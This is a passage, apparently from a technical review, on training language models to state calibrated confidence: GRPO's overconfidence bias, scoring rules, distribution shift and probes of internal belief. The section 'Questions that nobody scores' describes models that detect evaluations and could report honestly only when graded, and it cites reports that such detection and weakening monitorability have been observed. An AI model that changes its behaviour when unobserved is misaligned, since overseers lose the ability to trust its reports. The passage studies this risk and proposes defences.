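| 0.85 and 0.95 | +0.01 | −0.09 | −0.02 | +0.4 |

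An occasional large penalty normally restrains an overconfident forecaster. The division shrinks that penalty to the same size as the frequent small gains.

Bereket and Leskovec (2025) identified this bias in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* and traced how it develops. While the model's reports are still spread evenly over the scale, the normalised advantages are nearly correct. Once the reports settle near the true probability, the advantages start to favour overconfident reports, and the bias grows as the model becomes more overconfident.

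They then trained models with a log-score reward. The simplest, which was not a language model, chose one of 99 probabilities for each of 20 categories of question, each with its own randomly drawn rate of "yes" answers. With normalised GRPO, it ended up reporting 0.01 for every category with a rate below one half and 0.99 for every category with a rate above it. Its ECE was 0.239, which is about what such rounding should produce, since a random probability is on average 0.25 from the nearer of 0 and 1. Without the division, the ECE was 0.002.

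For a realistic test, they trained Qwen3-4B on experiments that turn down the activity of one gene at a time. The model predicted how likely turning down a gene was to strongly affect a given pattern of activity in other genes, and was tested on genes outside the training set.

| Algorithm | ECE, synthetic data | ECE, gene experiments | AUROC, gene experiments | Accuracy, gene experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
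| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 0.69 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.72 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.72 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.72 | 67% |

RLOO compares each response's reward with the mean reward of the others, and PPO compares it with the critic's prediction. Unlike GRPO, neither divides by the spread of the group's rewards, and both produced calibrated models. A developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed GRPO's overconfidence, because accuracy here means being on the right side of 50%, which overconfidence hardly affects. The problem was visible in the reward on validation questions, which began to fall early in GRPO training.

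### Events with several outcomes

Ye and colleagues extend the analysis to events with any number of outcomes. Let pₖ be the probability of outcome k given the evidence the model has found, and let σₖ be the standard deviation of the scores across the model's reports when outcome k occurs. They prove that, for large groups with the same evidence, normalised training moves towards probabilities proportional to

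pₖ / (σₖ + ε)

instead of towards pₖ. The two agree only if all the σₖ are equal.

With two outcomes, this reproduces the drift described above. If p = 0.7 and the reports cluster around 0.7, the new target is about 0.84. Once the reports reach 0.84, the target is about 0.93. With more outcomes, the target can be sharper or flatter than the true probabilities. For example, if the true probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the scores vary half as much under the first outcome as under the other two, the target becomes 0.67, 0.20 and 0.13, which is overconfident. If they vary twice as much, the target becomes 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27, and the most likely outcome no longer has the highest probability. Ye and colleagues show that the target is at least as sharp as the true probabilities when more likely outcomes have smaller spreads.

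They trained their forecasting model, GLM-4.5-Air, with and without the division under two rewards. The table gives scores for 3,188 forecasts after 39 training steps, with unusable outputs counted as the worst possible forecast.

| Reward | Division by the spread | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) | Unusable forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | yes | 0.763 | −2.005 | 121 |
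| Brier | no | 0.673 | −1.515 | 3 |
| Log | yes | 0.779 | −2.127 | 10 |
| Log | no | 0.687 | −1.542 | 13 |

Under the log reward, normalised training left the model with a worse Brier score than the 0.731 it had before training. Under the Brier reward, unusable outputs explain part of the gap. Ye and colleagues therefore also compared only the forecasts usable in both versions, and leaving out the division still improved both scores significantly under both rewards. The difference in accuracy was not significant. By Murphy's decomposition, normalisation mainly harmed calibration and reduced resolution only a little. The normalised models were too confident, as in the gene experiments.

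Some forecasting researchers had already moved away from standard GRPO. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) compared several algorithms on yes-or-no questions about the news. Its best forecaster was an ensemble of seven models trained with ReMax, which had a Brier score of 0.190. ReMax compares each response with the one the model produces when it always picks the most likely next token.

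### When each response has its own outcome

All these experiments scored every response in a group against the same outcome. When a model answers questions, a group can contain both right and wrong responses. The algorithm then divides all their rewards by the same standard deviation, so a confident error keeps its large penalty relative to the small gain from a confident success. In a large group, the division changes the size of the update for that question but not its direction. For example, if the model answers a question correctly 70% of the time, reports of 0.65 and 0.75 both earn 0.4875 on average under the RLCR reward, y − (q − y)², so neither has an advantage over the other before or after the division.

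However, the bias returns in any group whose answers are all right or all wrong, because they again share the same outcome. If the success probability is 0.9, this happens in 43% of groups of eight. The rewards in such a group differ only through the stated confidence, so their spread is small, and dividing by it makes the update to confidence especially large. A model that gives the same misremembered date every time will always produce such a group for that question.

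The division also weights questions differently. If a model can't tell two kinds of question apart, the confidence it gives to both drifts from its overall success rate towards its success rate on the more heavily weighted kind. Leaving out the division removes both problems.

### Five proper rules, five different forecasters

Without the division, the shape of the scoring rule again affects training. A small misreport lowers the expected reward by about w(p)(q − p)²/2, so training corrects misreports most strongly where w is large. Turtel and colleagues compared five strictly proper rules by training GPT-OSS-120B with each, using the same data, number of steps and settings.

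For the Brier score, the weight w is constant, while for the log score it grows towards 0% and 100%. The spherical score rewards the probability given to the actual outcome, divided by √(q² + (1 − q)²), so it penalizes errors near 50% up to 2.8 times as much as errors near 0% or 100%. The other two rules come from a family with adjustable weights. Beta(2,8) has its largest weight at 12.5%. Beta(8,8) concentrates its weight around 50%, where it penalizes a small error about 1,300 times as much as an equal error near 10%.

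The researchers used GRPO without the division. They also left out the usual penalty for departing from the original model, because balancing forecast quality against similarity to that model changes which report is best. The table gives results on the 965 test questions, with five forecasts per question.

| Training reward | Brier score | Log score | ECE | AUROC | Average tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
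| None (original model) | 0.186 | −0.559 | 0.110 | 0.725 | 663 |
| Log | 0.165 | −0.513 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.165 | −0.519 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | −0.527 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | −0.522 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | −0.554 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 2,692 |

All five rules have the same optimum, yet the ECE after training ranges from 0.043 to 0.095. Beta(8,8) did worst, probably because fewer than 30% of the events happened and this rule hardly corrects low forecasts.

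The other differences are small, and some are due to chance. When the researchers repeated the log and Brier training three times each, the models trained on the log score had a slightly better average Brier score than those trained on the Brier score (0.1651 against 0.1662). They also had a lower average ECE (0.043 against 0.066) and the same average AUROC.

The Brier-trained and log-trained models differed more consistently in the kind of errors they made than in the size of those errors. Turtel and colleagues used a statistical model to split each improvement in Brier score into less bias (forecasts that are too high or too low overall), less noise (variation unrelated to the outcome) and more information. In the repeated runs, Brier training added more information, while log training left less noise and less bias. The difference matters when someone can combine several forecasts, because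 that averages out noise. Taking the median of five improved the Brier-trained model's score from 0.165 to 0.161 and the log-trained model's from 0.165 to 0.163.

The study shows that properness alone doesn't determine what a model learns in 200 training steps. It doesn't show that any rule is best in general, because it covers one base model and one dataset, and the researchers did not tune the settings separately for each rule.

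### The log score's unlimited penalty

Under the log score, one bad forecast can dominate an update. Suppose seven forecasts in a group are 0.3, the eighth is 0.001, and the event happens. The eighth forecast has an advantage of −5.0 under the log score and −0.44 under the Brier score. If the eighth forecast were one in a million instead, its log-score advantage would be −11.0, while its Brier advantage would barely change. A forecast of exactly zero would receive an infinite penalty, which no training algorithm can use.

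Developers therefore limit the penalty, and how they do it affects properness. Turtel and colleagues clip the report to between 0.001 and 0.999 before scoring it. Within that range, only the honest report gets the best expected score. But an honest report of 0.0005 ties with 0.001 and with 0, so the rule is proper but not strictly proper outside the range.

Ye and colleagues' log reward puts a floor of 0.001 under the probability given to whatever happened. They prove that this rule is not proper. For example, a model that thinks an event has a probability of 0.0005 does best by reporting 0. If the event happens, reports of 0 and 0.0005 are both raised to 0.001 and earn the same reward. If it doesn't happen, reporting 0 earns slightly more.

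The incentive to report 0 also applies to some probabilities above the floor. At a probability of 0.2%, an honest report scores −0.0144 on average and a report of 0 scores −0.0138. Honest reports score higher only above about 0.27%. The gains are tiny, and the distortion won't matter for most questions. It could matter for forecasts of rare disasters, where the user may need to know whether the probability is 0.2% or zero.

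Another option is to restrict what the model can report. Bereket and Leskovec allowed only whole percentages from 1 to 99, which limits the worst log score to −4.6 without changing the incentive within that range. Developers also have to choose a penalty for outputs that contain no readable forecast. If this penalty were milder than the one for a bad forecast, a model could gain by writing nonsense when it was probably wrong. Turtel and colleagues set the penalty at −8 for the log reward, below the worst valid score of −6.9.

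### One noisy outcome per forecast

Even an unbiased update can be mostly noise. In *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to estimate the probability that the team in possession will win, at a given point in an American football game. When they rewarded the model with the Brier score against the actual result, its calibration got worse.

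Suppose the team has a 70% chance of winning and the model is choosing between reports of 0.7 and 0.8. Reporting 0.8 scores 0.05 better than reporting 0.7 if the team wins and 0.15 worse if it loses. The honest report therefore scores 0.01 better on average, but the exaggerated one scores better in seven games out of ten. The standard error of the average difference shrinks to 0.01 only after more than 80 independent games.

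The noise also damaged the model's reasoning. Ordinary training gives every token in a response the same advantage, so when a forecast happens to be close to the result, training reinforces whatever argument came before it. Singh and colleagues found that optimising the final probability made the written reasoning incoherent.

The researchers made two changes. First, they replaced the result of the game with the share of past games that teams had won from a similar situation. If that share is 70%, a report of 0.7 always scores 0.01 better than a report of 0.8. Second, they avoided applying the training signal to the reasoning, either by having the model forecast without reasoning or by applying the update only to the forecast tokens. When the model forecast directly, it was as well calibrated as the betting market. When it reasoned first and the update applied only to the forecast tokens,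 its reasoning remained coherent and supported the forecast.

The first repair rewards the model for matching past win rates, so the model has no incentive to use information that those rates leave out. Consistent with this, the trained model's Brier score was no better than that of a simple table of such rates. The betting market did slightly better, which Singh and colleagues attribute to live information about the game. Bereket and Leskovec make the same objection to training on estimated probabilities. They add that reliable estimates may not exist in advance, which is likely for one-off political events.

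Training without the division improved calibration in both the gene experiments and the news forecasts, even though they also had only one outcome per question. But Bereket and Leskovec caution that a calibrated probability doesn't show that the reasoning behind it is rigorous.

### Training the answer and the confidence separately

Keeping training signals apart may also help when a model answers questions. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue that improving an overconfident model's accuracy conflicts with improving its calibration. Their proof assumes that right answers tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones. Under this assumption, an update that makes right answers more likely raises average confidence, while calibration requires lowering it.

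The proof compares confidence with a fixed accuracy, but the update raises accuracy. Suppose a model states 0.95 confidence for right answers and 0.85 for wrong ones. At 60% accuracy, its average confidence is 0.91, which is 0.31 above its accuracy. At 70% accuracy, its average confidence is 0.92, and the gap falls to 0.22. Higher accuracy has improved calibration even though confidence rose. Accuracy and calibration are also compatible at the optimum, since Damani and colleagues proved that the best policy under the RLCR reward gives the most likely answer with calibrated confidence.

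There is a simpler way in which the combined reward could hurt accuracy. The RLCR reward equals 2qy − q², so a right answer earns 2q more than a wrong one with the same confidence. On a hard problem where the model reports 0.2, being right is worth only 0.4, compared with 1 under a correctness reward. A model that has learned to doubt itself on hard problems therefore gets a weaker push to solve them. (Dividing by the group's spread would largely cancel this effect, so the step that distorts forecasts may help accuracy here.)

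In DCPO, Ma and colleagues' method, the model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence. Correctness determines the advantage for the tokens before the marker, and a separate confidence reward determines the advantage for those after it. The confidence reward therefore can't directly reinforce a particular answer, but an update to one part can still affect the other because the same weights produce both.

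The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and averaged the results over five benchmarks.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| Correctness reward | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| DCPO without separate advantages | 57.3% | 0.258 |

DCPO was about four percentage points more accurate than RLCR and had a similar ECE. On LiveCodeBench v5, a set of programming problems, accuracy was 32.0% with the correctness reward, 31.4% with DCPO and 26.7% with RLCR. The two calibration methods again had nearly the same ECE. So in these experiments, separation mainly improved accuracy over RLCR.

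The evidence that RLCR itself lowered accuracy in mathematics is weaker. The correctness-trained model scored 60.4% when it only had to answer and 57.4% when it also had to state a confidence. The RLCR model scored less than one percentage point below that. Damani and colleagues found no measurable loss in mathematics either.

DCPO's confidence reward is not proper because it uses absolute error against a smoothed target. The target is a weighted average of the response's own outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and the accuracy of the whole group. Suppose the weights are equal, the group is large, and 70% of its answers are right. The target is then 0.85 for right answers and 0.35 for wrong ones. If the model can't tell which answers are right, it minimizes its expected absolute error by reporting 0.85, although the honest report is 0.7. Squaring the error would make 0.7 the best report, because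 the average target is 0.7.

When group accuracy is the only target, the incentive to exaggerate disappears in a large group, because every response in a group with 70% accuracy has the same target of 0.7. But when Ma and colleagues tried this, the average ECE rose from 0.128 to 0.209. It was 0.038 on MATH-500, where the model solved 91% of the problems, and 0.433 on the 2025 AIME, where it solved 30%. Using only each response's own outcome as the target gave an ECE of 0.138, even though absolute error then rewards rounding to 0 or 1. With targets this different, the report that maximized the reward was a poor guide to which version would be better calibrated on the tests.

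## Does calibration survive a change of questions?

A training reward is an average over the training questions. Under the Brier score, a model's stated confidence q affects that reward only through the average of (q − p)² over those questions, where p is the success probability. Two models can therefore earn the same reward in training and state very different confidences on other questions. Researchers use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between the training cases and later ones.

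Suppose a model learns to report 0.8 confidence whenever its answer to a mathematics problem is a whole number. In training, such answers are right 80% of the time, so the report is calibrated and its expected Brier score is 0.16 (lower is better). On a harder exam, whole-number answers are right only 40% of the time. The model still reports 0.8, so its expected score is (0.8 − 0.4)² + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.40. Reporting 0.4 instead would score 0.24. Another model might base its confidence on difficulty, and have reported 0.8 in training because the problems were fairly easy. It would have earned the same training reward, but it could lower its confidence on the exam.

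Damani and colleagues trained two classifiers to estimate whether the correctness-trained model's answers were right. Both started from the same model and learned from the same answers, but one was trained with the Brier score and the other with the log score. On HotpotQA, the source of their training questions, both had a Brier score of 0.22, and nothing in the results suggested that either would be badly calibrated on other questions. On SimpleQA, a set of short questions about obscure facts, the Brier classifier had an ECE of 0.06 and the log classifier 0.64. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the Brier classifier had an ECE of 0.63 and the log classifier 0.07.

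### From HotpotQA to six other datasets

After training a model on HotpotQA with RLCR, their calibration reward, Damani and colleagues tested it on six other datasets: SimpleQA, GSM8K, TriviaQA, MATH-500, CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) and GPQA (graduate-level science). Its ECE rose from 0.03 on HotpotQA to an average of 0.21 on these six. The original model averaged 0.40 on them, the correctness-trained model 0.46, the log classifier 0.24 and the Brier classifier 0.33.

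The last column of the table gives the Brier score the RLCR model would get on each dataset if it reported its accuracy on that dataset as its confidence in every answer.

| Test set | RLCR accuracy | ECE, original model | ECE, correctness reward | ECE, log classifier | ECE, RLCR | Brier, RLCR | Brier, constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 12.1% | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
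| TriviaQA | 60.8% | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.3% | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| GPQA | 41.5% | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| MATH-500 | 45.4% | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| GSM8K | 86.3% | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Average | 56.2% | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.17 |

The RLCR model clearly beat the constant only on TriviaQA. The comparison is harsh, since nobody knows a model's accuracy on new questions in advance. But the model's confidence still helped to tell right answers from wrong ones. Its AUROC averaged 0.68 on the six datasets, almost the same as the 0.69 on HotpotQA. The change of questions affected the ordering of the confidences much less than their level.

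The model was mostly underconfident on CommonsenseQA and mostly overconfident on SimpleQA. On CommonsenseQA only 8.7% of the answers were wrong, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.087 of the ECE of 0.30, and the rest must be underconfidence. On SimpleQA only 12.1% were right, so most of the ECE of 0.34 must be overconfidence. These figures imply an average confidence of roughly 61% to 79% on CommonsenseQA and 22% to 46% on SimpleQA. The model's confidence was lower on the harder questions, but it fell much less than its accuracy did.

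On CommonsenseQA, the original model had an ECE of 0.00, and calibration training made calibration worse. The correctness-trained model was also well calibrated there, but only because its confidence is always between 85% and 100% and it happened to be right 91% of the time. Damani and colleagues call this match between confidence and accuracy spurious.

Training on mathematics gave similar results. On five unfamiliar datasets, the RLCR model had an average ECE of 0.25, against 0.45 for the original model. The version that first learned from DeepSeek-R1's analyses had a lower ECE, 0.18, but its accuracy was only 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for plain RLCR. The researchers found that it often worked out the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number as its final answer. A one-sentence warning against this in the prompt raised its accuracy to 49.8% and its ECE to 0.21.

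### Confidence before and after reasoning

In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) ask the model for its confidence twice. Before reasoning, the model estimates how likely it is to solve the problem, and the reward compares this estimate with the share of its responses to that problem that are correct. After answering, the model states its confidence in the answer, and the reward compares this with whether that answer is correct. Both comparisons use squared error.

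The researchers trained two models from Cohere, with 7 and 30 billion parameters, on mathematics problems with numerical answers. The table gives the ECE of the confidence each model stated after answering. In the swapped version, the researchers exchanged the targets of the two confidences.

| Test set | 7B, RLCR | 7B, swapped | 7B, CALIBER | 30B, RLCR | 30B, swapped | 30B, CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
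| Mathematics (familiar) | 0.092 | 0.024 | 0.028 | 0.029 | 0.087 | 0.022 |
| GPQA | 0.149 | 0.123 | 0.093 | 0.130 | 0.143 | 0.025 |
| TriviaQA | 0.161 | 0.128 | 0.082 | 0.144 | 0.256 | 0.111 |
| SimpleQA | 0.546 | 0.529 | 0.296 | 0.437 | 0.536 | 0.399 |

For the smaller model, the swapped version and CALIBER did equally well on familiar mathematics, but the swapped version's error on SimpleQA was almost twice CALIBER's. A developer who tested only on mathematics would have had no reason to prefer CALIBER.

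However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the targets. CALIBER began with a warm-up that rewarded only the confidence stated before reasoning, which lasted for 400 of the smaller model's 500 training steps. The swapped version received a correctness reward throughout. Correctness training tends to produce overconfidence, so some of CALIBER's advantage may come from having less of that training.

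Finlay and colleagues interpret the SimpleQA results separately because every method answered only about 5% of the questions correctly, so the calibration figures rest on few right answers. That is a good reason to be cautious about AUROC, but the overconfidence is too large to be an accident of small numbers. The larger CALIBER model's average confidence must have been at least 35%, while only about 5% of its answers were right. Always reporting zero confidence would have given an ECE of about 0.05.

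### When familiar questions are hard too

Lee and Lee (2026) found a much smaller difference between familiar and unfamiliar tests in *RL-ARC*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on five mathematics datasets and six others. With RLCR, the average ECE was 0.22 on the mathematics datasets and 0.20 on the others. With their own method, it was 0.18 and 0.16. At face value, calibration did not get worse when the subject changed.

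But the mathematics average includes competition problems far harder than most of the training questions. RLCR's ECE was 0.03 on new problems from Big-Math, the dataset used for training, and 0.57 on the 2024 AIME, where the model solved 7% of the 30 problems. When Lee and Lee trained on HotpotQA instead, calibration was, as usual, worse on unfamiliar questions. RLCR's ECE rose from 0.07 on familiar questions to 0.20 on unfamiliar ones, and RL-ARC's rose from 0.06 to 0.16.

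Calibration can worsen on harder problems even when the subject stays the same. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, the RLCR model had an ECE of 0.051 on MATH-500, where it solved 90% of the problems, and 0.224 on the 2024 AIME, where it solved 33%.

RL-ARC asks for a confidence r in the reasoning as well as a confidence a in the answer. The reward is

1 − (1 − a)² − 0.4(a − r)² for a right answer, and
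−a² − 0.15r² for a wrong one.

This rule is not proper for a, because the best value of a is slightly below the answer's chance of being right. It is about 0.47 when that chance is 50% and about 0.67 when it is 70%. This slight caution helps on questions where models are overconfident.

However, the lean doesn't explain the improvement. Lee and Lee also removed the term 0.4(a − r)², so that the best a equals p again. The average ECE on unfamiliar questions was then 0.15, slightly better than with the full reward. This simpler reward is highest when the model always reports r = 0, so it doesn't reward changing a. Perhaps training the model to lower r also lowered a, since the same weights produce both.

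### Why calibration carries over at all

Calibration training may simply make a model less confident about everything, which helps wherever it was overconfident. Lee and Lee tested this by randomly reassigning the RL-ARC model's confidences among its answers. On unfamiliar questions, the ECE rose only from 0.16 to 0.19, while the correctness-trained model had an ECE of 0.50. About nine tenths of the improvement therefore did not depend on which answer received which confidence. A general drop in confidence would also explain why RLCR helped on SimpleQA and hurt on CommonsenseQA. It can't fully explain the results for Damani and colleagues' model, whose confidences still distinguished some right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.68.

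Damani and colleagues propose three other explanations, and their experiments bear on each to some degree:

- **Written analysis.** Reasoning about uncertainty may help the model notice what it doesn't know. When the researchers told the RLCR model to skip its analysis, its average ECE on unfamiliar datasets rose from 0.21 to 0.26. Asking the correctness-trained model for an analysis lowered its ECE from 0.46 to 0.39. The analysis helps, but the reward matters more.
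- **A moving target.** During reinforcement learning, the model's accuracy keeps changing and its confidence has to keep up, which may teach it something more general than a fixed set of answers would. Ma and colleagues found that calibration training on responses that did not come from the current model raised the ECE from 0.128 to 0.223. They measured this on mathematics after training on mathematics, so it shows a benefit for learning but not for transfer.
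- **Shared representations.** A model that judges its own answers can draw on whatever it computed while producing them. But when the researchers applied the calibration reward only to the analysis and confidence of the correctness-trained model, its ECE on unfamiliar datasets was 0.25 and its AUROC 0.57. The separate log classifier did equally well, at 0.24 and 0.58. Using one network for both tasks was not enough here, although the correctness-trained model may have been a poor starting point.

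The choice of scoring rule seems to matter little. A version of RLCR with the log score also had an average ECE of 0.21 on the unfamiliar datasets.

Finlay and colleagues suggest that asking the model to state its confidence before reasoning teaches it to estimate its chance of success from the question alone (its subject, format or difficulty). They did not test this explanation.

### Calibrated overall, wrong on one subject

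A model can be calibrated on a whole set of questions and badly miscalibrated on part of it. Suppose it reports 70% confidence on each of 50 history questions and 50 chemistry questions, and gets 90% of the history and 50% of the chemistry right. Its overall accuracy is 70%, so its ECE is zero. A chemist who asks it only chemistry questions will find it overconfident by 20 percentage points. For her, the questions have changed, even though half of the original set was chemistry.

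Combining datasets can hide miscalibration on individual ones. Damani and colleagues plot accuracy against confidence for all six unfamiliar datasets together, and the RLCR model's curve lies much closer to the ideal line than the correctness-trained model's. This may be partly because overconfidence on SimpleQA cancels out underconfidence on CommonsenseQA.

The problem is likely to be worse when a model's confidences bunch around a few values, because each value then has to cover many kinds of question. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) found this bunching even after training with RLCR or with DCPO, Ma and colleagues' method.

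A Brier reward favours separate confidences for history and chemistry, but the incentive to get each subject right is proportional to its share of the training questions. If chemistry makes up 1% of them, correcting a confidence error of 20 percentage points there improves the average score by only 0.01 × 0.04 = 0.0004, which training may easily miss.

Multicalibration, an idea from research on algorithmic fairness, addresses this problem by requiring confidences to be calibrated within every group on a chosen list, such as each subject, language and level of difficulty. The groups may overlap. One way to do this is to find a group and a confidence value where the stated confidence differs from the observed frequency, replace the confidence with the frequency for those cases, and repeat.

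The search has to end, because each correction improves the Brier score. Correcting a gap of d in a share w of the cases lowers the score by wd². If we correct only gaps of at least 0.1 that affect at least 1% of the cases, each correction lowers the score by at least 0.0001. Since the Brier score lies between 0 and 1, there can be at most 10,000 corrections.

Multicalibration preserves calibration when the proportions of the groups change, as long as the accuracy at each confidence value stays the same within each group. For example, if 70% of the answers given 70% confidence are right in history and also in chemistry, then 70% are right in any mixture of the two. The guarantee doesn't cover a subject that wasn't included as a group, or chemistry questions that become harder. It also needs enough graded answers at each confidence value in every group, so adding groups means more grading.

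### Questions that nobody scores

The setting can change while the questions stay the same. In training, a grader scores every answer, but in ordinary use usually nobody does. If a model can tell these settings apart, it can report its confidence honestly when it is being scored, claim 95% confidence in every other answer, and still earn the full training reward.

A model may be able to tell from the prompt alone whether it is in a setting like training or in ordinary conversation. Damani and colleagues tested their RLCR models with the system prompts used in training, which ask for a confidence between 0 and 1 in a marked field. Their results therefore don't show whether the models are equally well calibrated when they tell a user in conversation that they are "fairly sure".

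A model may also notice signs of a test. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic found models that recognised an evaluation in some scenarios and changed their behaviour. The company also thinks its models may notice tests more consistently than researchers believe. Such changes may be getting harder to catch. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that allow monitors to catch a misbehaving system are weakening.

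Suspecting a test gives a model no reason to misreport unless something else pulls its confidence away from p. Suppose earlier training has taught a model that users reward a confident tone, with a bonus of 0.2q. If it thinks there is a probability t that a Brier score applies and otherwise expects the bonus, its expected reward is highest at

q = p + 0.1(1 − t)/t.

With p = 0.7, the best report is 0.71 if the model is 90% sure that it is being scored, 0.8 if it is 50% sure, and 1 if it is 25% sure. This applies only to a model that weighs expected rewards. Højmark and colleagues' experiments with OpenAI's o3 suggest that reinforcement learning can make models more inclined to do so, but the experiments did not involve stated confidence. Researchers could test for the effect by asking the same questions with and without signs of an evaluation and comparing the model's stated confidence.

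### Three remedies

Damani and colleagues expect more varied training questions to improve calibration on unfamiliar ones. Their results show that the choice of training data matters. On SimpleQA, the RLCR model trained on HotpotQA had an ECE of 0.34, and the one trained on mathematics had 0.54, with the same accuracy of 12%. But each model was trained on a single dataset, so the comparison doesn't test whether variety helps.

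Training on varied questions gives a limited guarantee. Suppose no kind of question is more than k times as common in use as in training, and the model's confidence q and success probability p for each kind stay the same. Then the average of (q − p)² in use is at most k times its average in training. If the training average is 0.01 and k is 5, the average in use is at most 0.05. If a kind of question that comes up in use never appeared in training, no finite k is large enough, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

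A developer can also recalibrate the model on graded answers from the new setting. In the whole-number cue example, this would mean replacing 80% with 40%, which improves the Brier score from 0.40 to 0.24. With 100 independently graded answers at a given confidence, the standard error of the observed frequency is at most five percentage points. The corrected confidences are then approximately right on average, as long as the questions keep coming from the same source.

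Recalibration suits models like Damani and colleagues', whose confidences held up better as a ranking of answers than as estimates of accuracy. Even giving every SimpleQA answer the same confidence, equal to the model's accuracy on that dataset, would improve its Brier score there from 0.24 to 0.11. But no single correction would work everywhere, because confidence has to come down on SimpleQA and go up on CommonsenseQA. To choose the right correction, the developer needs to know which kind of question the model is answering.

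Continued scoring after deployment has the strongest guarantee. Foster and Hart's calibeating, which corrects forecasts using past outcomes, removes the original calibration error in the long run for any sequence of questions, even one chosen by an opponent. The guarantee covers the long-run average, not the next answer, so a sudden change can cause many errors before there are enough new outcomes to correct the forecasts. The method also works only if the outcomes become known.

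Developers see only some outcomes, and those may be unrepresentative. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and users report back on half of its wrong answers but only a tenth of its right ones. Among the answers with feedback, 0.08/(0.08 + 0.10), or 44%, are right. A developer who recalibrated on this feedback would lower the model's stated confidence from an accurate 80% to 44%.

Grading a random sample of answers from ordinary use avoids this bias. If the developer draws the sample after the model has answered, the model's behavior cannot depend on which answers will be graded. The sample's average Brier score is then an unbiased estimate of the score in ordinary use, even if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. The sample still gives a poor estimate for rare subjects, since 1,000 answers would include only about ten from a subject that makes up 1% of use. Some answers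 are also hard to grade however much the developer spends, and those may be the ones where users most need calibrated confidence.

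## Does stated confidence match what the model internally represents?

Whether a model keeps reporting honestly when nobody scores it may depend on how it produces its stated confidence. Scoring rule theory assumes a forecaster who already has a belief. If she thinks rain has a 70% chance, that one number guides her report, the bets she accepts and whether she takes an umbrella. A language model may contain no single number that guides both its reports and its other choices. Researchers have found several signals that could count as an internal belief, but these often conflict with one another and with what the model writes.

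### Four measures of internal belief

A probe is a small classifier that predicts whether a model's answer is correct from the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute on the way to an output. To train one, researchers record activations while the model answers thousands of questions, then grade the answers. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests probes on two reasoning models, using activations from just before each model wrote its answer. On four sets of factual questions, the expected calibration error (ECE) of the models' stated confidence was 5 to 38 times as high as that of the probes.

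The activations therefore contain information about correctness that the stated number leaves out. But the probes learned their probability scale from graded answers, so some of their good calibration comes from the grading. The probes were also better at distinguishing easy questions from hard ones than right answers from wrong ones. When a model gave both right and wrong answers to the same question in different attempts, the probes distinguished them with an AUROC of only about 0.65. Choosing the attempt with the highest probe score worked about as well as taking a majority vote.

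Token probabilities can be read without an extra classifier. For example, before a model answers a multiple-choice question, it already has a probability for the letter "B". *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) found that these probabilities predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80 in four models that answered without reasoning. The same models' stated confidence reached only 0.51 to 0.68.

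In free text, a model may split its probability between several wordings of one answer. A model that reasons first has usually settled on an answer before writing it, so it gives the answer's tokens probabilities close to 1. For Damani and colleagues' correctness-trained model on HotpotQA, the average probability of the answer tokens had an AUROC of 0.72 but an ECE of 0.36.

Developers can also ask the same question many times and measure how often the answers agree. This requires no access to the model's internals, but a model that repeats the same misconception every time has perfect agreement. Agreement also depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how often the model picks less likely tokens. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) raised a forecasting model's temperature from 0.2 to 2.0, and agreement fell from 66% to 30%. Over most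 of that range, the model's accuracy stayed near 37% and its stated confidence near 50%. A measure of the model's belief should not change so much with a setting that barely affects accuracy.

Economists infer people's beliefs from the bets they accept, and researchers can test a model's confidence in a similar way. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models that a right answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned 0 and a wrong answer lost λ points. Answering raises the expected score only if confidence exceeds λ/(1 + λ), which is 50% for λ = 1 and 99% for λ = 100. The models barely changed how often they answered as the penalty rose. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano stated an average confidence of 51%. At penalties of 10 or more, its decision to answer or abstain was consistent with its stated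 confidence only 19% of the time.

The model's choices suggest that it is nearly certain, even though it expresses doubt when stating its confidence. But it may answer out of habit or because it failed to work out the threshold. To infer its beliefs from its choices, we have to assume that it is trying to earn points and can calculate how.

### Forecasts stated at 93%

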